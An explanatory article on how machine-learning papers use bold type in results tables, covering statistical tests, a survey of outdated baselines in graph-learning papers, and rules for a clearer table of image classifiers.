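Readers tend to take a bold number as the winner. Practical Cheminformatics' *Comparing Classification Models* (2023) criticizes "the dreaded bold table", which gives each method's mean and bolds the highest without any statistical test. *Even More Thoughts on ML Method Comparisons* (2025), from the same blog, instead plots two methods' results side by side and draws a line between results from the same split of the data.

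Several conventions are in use:

| What is in bold | What a reader can conclude | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The highest number | No other printed number is higher | A lead due to chance looks like a win |
| Everything not distinguishable from the highest | No test showed this model to be worse than the top one | Noisy results qualify easily |
| The highest number for each backbone | No comparable model has a higher number | Small groups produce many winners |
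| Nothing | Only what the numbers show | Readers have to search a long table |

*Task Matrices* (2025) tests a method based on linear maps. For a DINOv3 backbone on a set of traffic signs, it prints the method's score of 86.3 ± 0.7 in bold and the linear probe's 85.7 ± 0.2 in plain type. The numbers after the "±" are 95% intervals from five runs, so the 0.6-point gap has a p-value of about 0.08 at best. The fully fine-tuned model's 98.9% is not in bold, presumably because that model belongs to a different group.

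Bold can even mark a difference rather than a tie, so a caption has to define it. *RigidBench* (2026) presents a grid of pairwise comparisons between video generators and bolds the pairs whose 95% interval excludes an equal chance of winning.

Putting everything "not distinguishable from the best" in bold looks careful, but it doesn't identify a group of equal models. Suppose that four methods have five runs each:

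| Method | Mean ± standard deviation (%) | Gap to A (points) | p-value | Bold under this rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80.50 ± 0.10 | | | Yes |
| B | 80.38 ± 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.09 | Yes |
| C | 80.26 ± 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.005 | No |
| D | 79.90 ± 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.09 | Yes |

B can't be distinguished from A or C, but A and C can be distinguished from each other. "Not distinguishable" therefore doesn't divide the methods into groups, and which ones are bolded depends on which method comes first. D has the lowest mean but is still bolded because its runs vary so much. A method with a single run would be even harder to rule out, so the convention rewards people for doing fewer runs.

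Smaller test sets have the same effect. *MetroLLM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language models in transit kiosks, compared a small fine-tuned model with the same model before fine-tuning. On 238 cases, the fine-tuned model led by 1.97 points, with an interval of −0.17 to 4.16, so both would have been in bold. On 955 cases, the lead was slightly smaller, at 1.72 points, but the interval was 0.72 to 2.74, so only the fine-tuned model would have been in bold.

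Correcting for many comparisons makes this worse. *Optimising antibiotic switching via forecasting of patient physiology* (2026) applies a Bonferroni correction, bolds every model that does not differ significantly from the top one, and calls them all "significantly best". With three models in the table, a rival loses its bold type only if the top model beats it in more than 98.75% of bootstrap samples. With eleven models, the threshold rises to 99.75%. Adding eight weak models could therefore put a rival in bold even though its results had not changed.

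Williams also describes the model confidence set, a sounder version of the idea. The procedure starts with all the models and tests whether they are equally good. It removes one model each time the test finds a difference, and stops when the test finds none. The remaining set contains the best model with a chosen level of confidence. Models with noisy results can stay in the set too, so the models in it could be the best but are not necessarily equally good.

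It is usually best not to use bold type in a short table with a column of gaps. In a long table, bolding the highest number within each backbone group helps readers navigate, if the caption explains that the bold means nothing more.

### Judging 27,723 published results

Many tables combine new results with numbers copied from earlier papers, often without a measure of spread. Ritzert (2026) faced this problem on a large scale in *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*. He used language models to extract 27,723 results on 111 datasets from 885 papers about learning from graphs, and checked whether papers listed baselines below their best known performance.

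Where a paper did not state the number of runs, Ritzert assumed four. The last column below shows how large a gap must then be to count as significant, if every reported standard deviation is s:

| Standard deviations available | Ritzert's rule | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|
| For both results | Welch's t-test at the 5% level | 1.73 s |
| For one result | The other value must lie outside its 95% confidence interval | 1.59 s |
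| For neither | Any difference counts | Above 0 |

Ritzert points out that assuming four runs is cautious if the real number is larger. With ten runs, a gap of 0.94 s would be enough, while three runs would require 2.27 s. The rule for a single reported standard deviation is more lenient than it looks, because it treats the other value as exact. If that value came from a single run, the gap should exceed 3.56 s. The rule for missing spreads is the weakest, since it counts even a difference in the last decimal place.

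In 67.1% of the papers, at least one result was significantly worse than a value another paper had already reported for the same method. This was true of 16.8% of individual results. Some of these are probably false positives, because Ritzert did not correct for multiple comparisons and the best of many published values is partly due to luck. Papers may also use the same name for slightly different methods. However, the extraction missed about a third of the results in a check of ten papers, so it may have overlooked some better values.

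The differences were often large. In 38.5% of cases, using the best published value would have closed at least half the gap between the baseline and the best method on that dataset. Outdated results were less common on a group of datasets with a maintained leaderboard, where researchers can easily look up the strongest baseline.

Since 2022, about 80% of the papers have reported standard deviations for more than 30% of their results, up from 36.4% in 2017. For the rest, any judgement about small gaps depends on assumptions like Ritzert's.

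A result copied from another paper may not be comparable, even if it is reported with a spread. Erickson and colleagues found that benchmarks often used the same name for versions of a dataset with different features or even different prediction targets. Image-classifier results reported under the same dataset name can likewise differ in resolution, cropping and the probe used.

### A table that readers can check

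A leaderboard has no room for the results of statistical tests, so Ash and colleagues recommend showing the differences between methods with their confidence intervals. They consider this less critical in computer vision, because even small differences are likely to be significant in datasets with millions of observations. But the ImageNet validation set has only 50,000 images, which is often too few to establish that a gap of 0.3 points is significant.

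A good table of image classifiers follows a few rules:

- **Groups:** Rows with the same backbone, pretraining data and evaluation protocol stand together.
- **Decimals:** The spread has two significant digits, and the mean has as many decimals as the spread. This gives 80.31 ± 0.10 for a stable method and 44.0 ± 5.6 for a very unstable one.
- **Runs:** Each row states how many there were, and the caption says which stage they repeated and what the "±" means.
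- **Source:** Copied results carry a label and a reference. A blank spread stays blank.
- **Gap:** The main comparison has its difference and 95% interval in the same row.

If the full table runs over several pages, *Best Practices For Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* suggests putting it in an appendix and using a few plots in the main text.

The next two tables describe the same invented experiments. This is the version that many papers would print:

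| Method | ImageNet-1k top-1 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Supervised | 76.5 |
| Method P | 80.1 |
| Method Q | 81.3 |
| New method | 80.43 |
| New method (large) | **82.7** |

This is the revised version:

| Backbone and pretraining data | Method | Source | Runs | Top-1 accuracy (%) | New method's lead (points, 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet-1k | Supervised | Trained here | 5 | 79.92 ± 0.11 | 0.39 (0.24 to 0.54) |
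| ViT-B/16, ImageNet-1k | Method P | Trained here | 5 | 80.13 ± 0.12 | 0.18 (0.02 to 0.34) |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet-1k | Method P | Copied | Not stated | 80.1 | Not tested |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet-1k | New method | Trained here | 5 | 80.31 ± 0.10 | |
| ViT-L/16, ImageNet-22k | Method Q | Copied | 1 | 81.3 | 1.4 (0.9 to 1.9), checkpoints only |
| ViT-L/16, ImageNet-22k | New method | Trained here | 1 | 82.7 | |

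> Values with a "±" are means and standard deviations over pretraining runs, each followed by one fine-tuning run. The ViT-B/16 intervals cover variation between runs but not the choice of test images. The interval for the lead over Method P is −0.04 to 0.40 when it also covers the choice of images. Counting only variation between runs, both ViT-B/16 leads are significant after Holm's correction for two comparisons. The ViT-L/16 interval covers only the choice of test images and assumes that the two models disagree as often as their accuracies allow.

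In the revised table, the new method's lead over supervised training falls from 3.9 points to 0.4, mostly because the first table used a supervised result from an old training recipe. The revised table also replaces the new method's 80.43%, which was the best of five runs, with the mean of those runs.

Only the large model's result is bold in the first table, even though that model had a bigger backbone and more pretraining data than most of the others. If both evaluations used the same procedure, its 1.4-point lead over Method Q is too large to be due to chance in the selection of test images.
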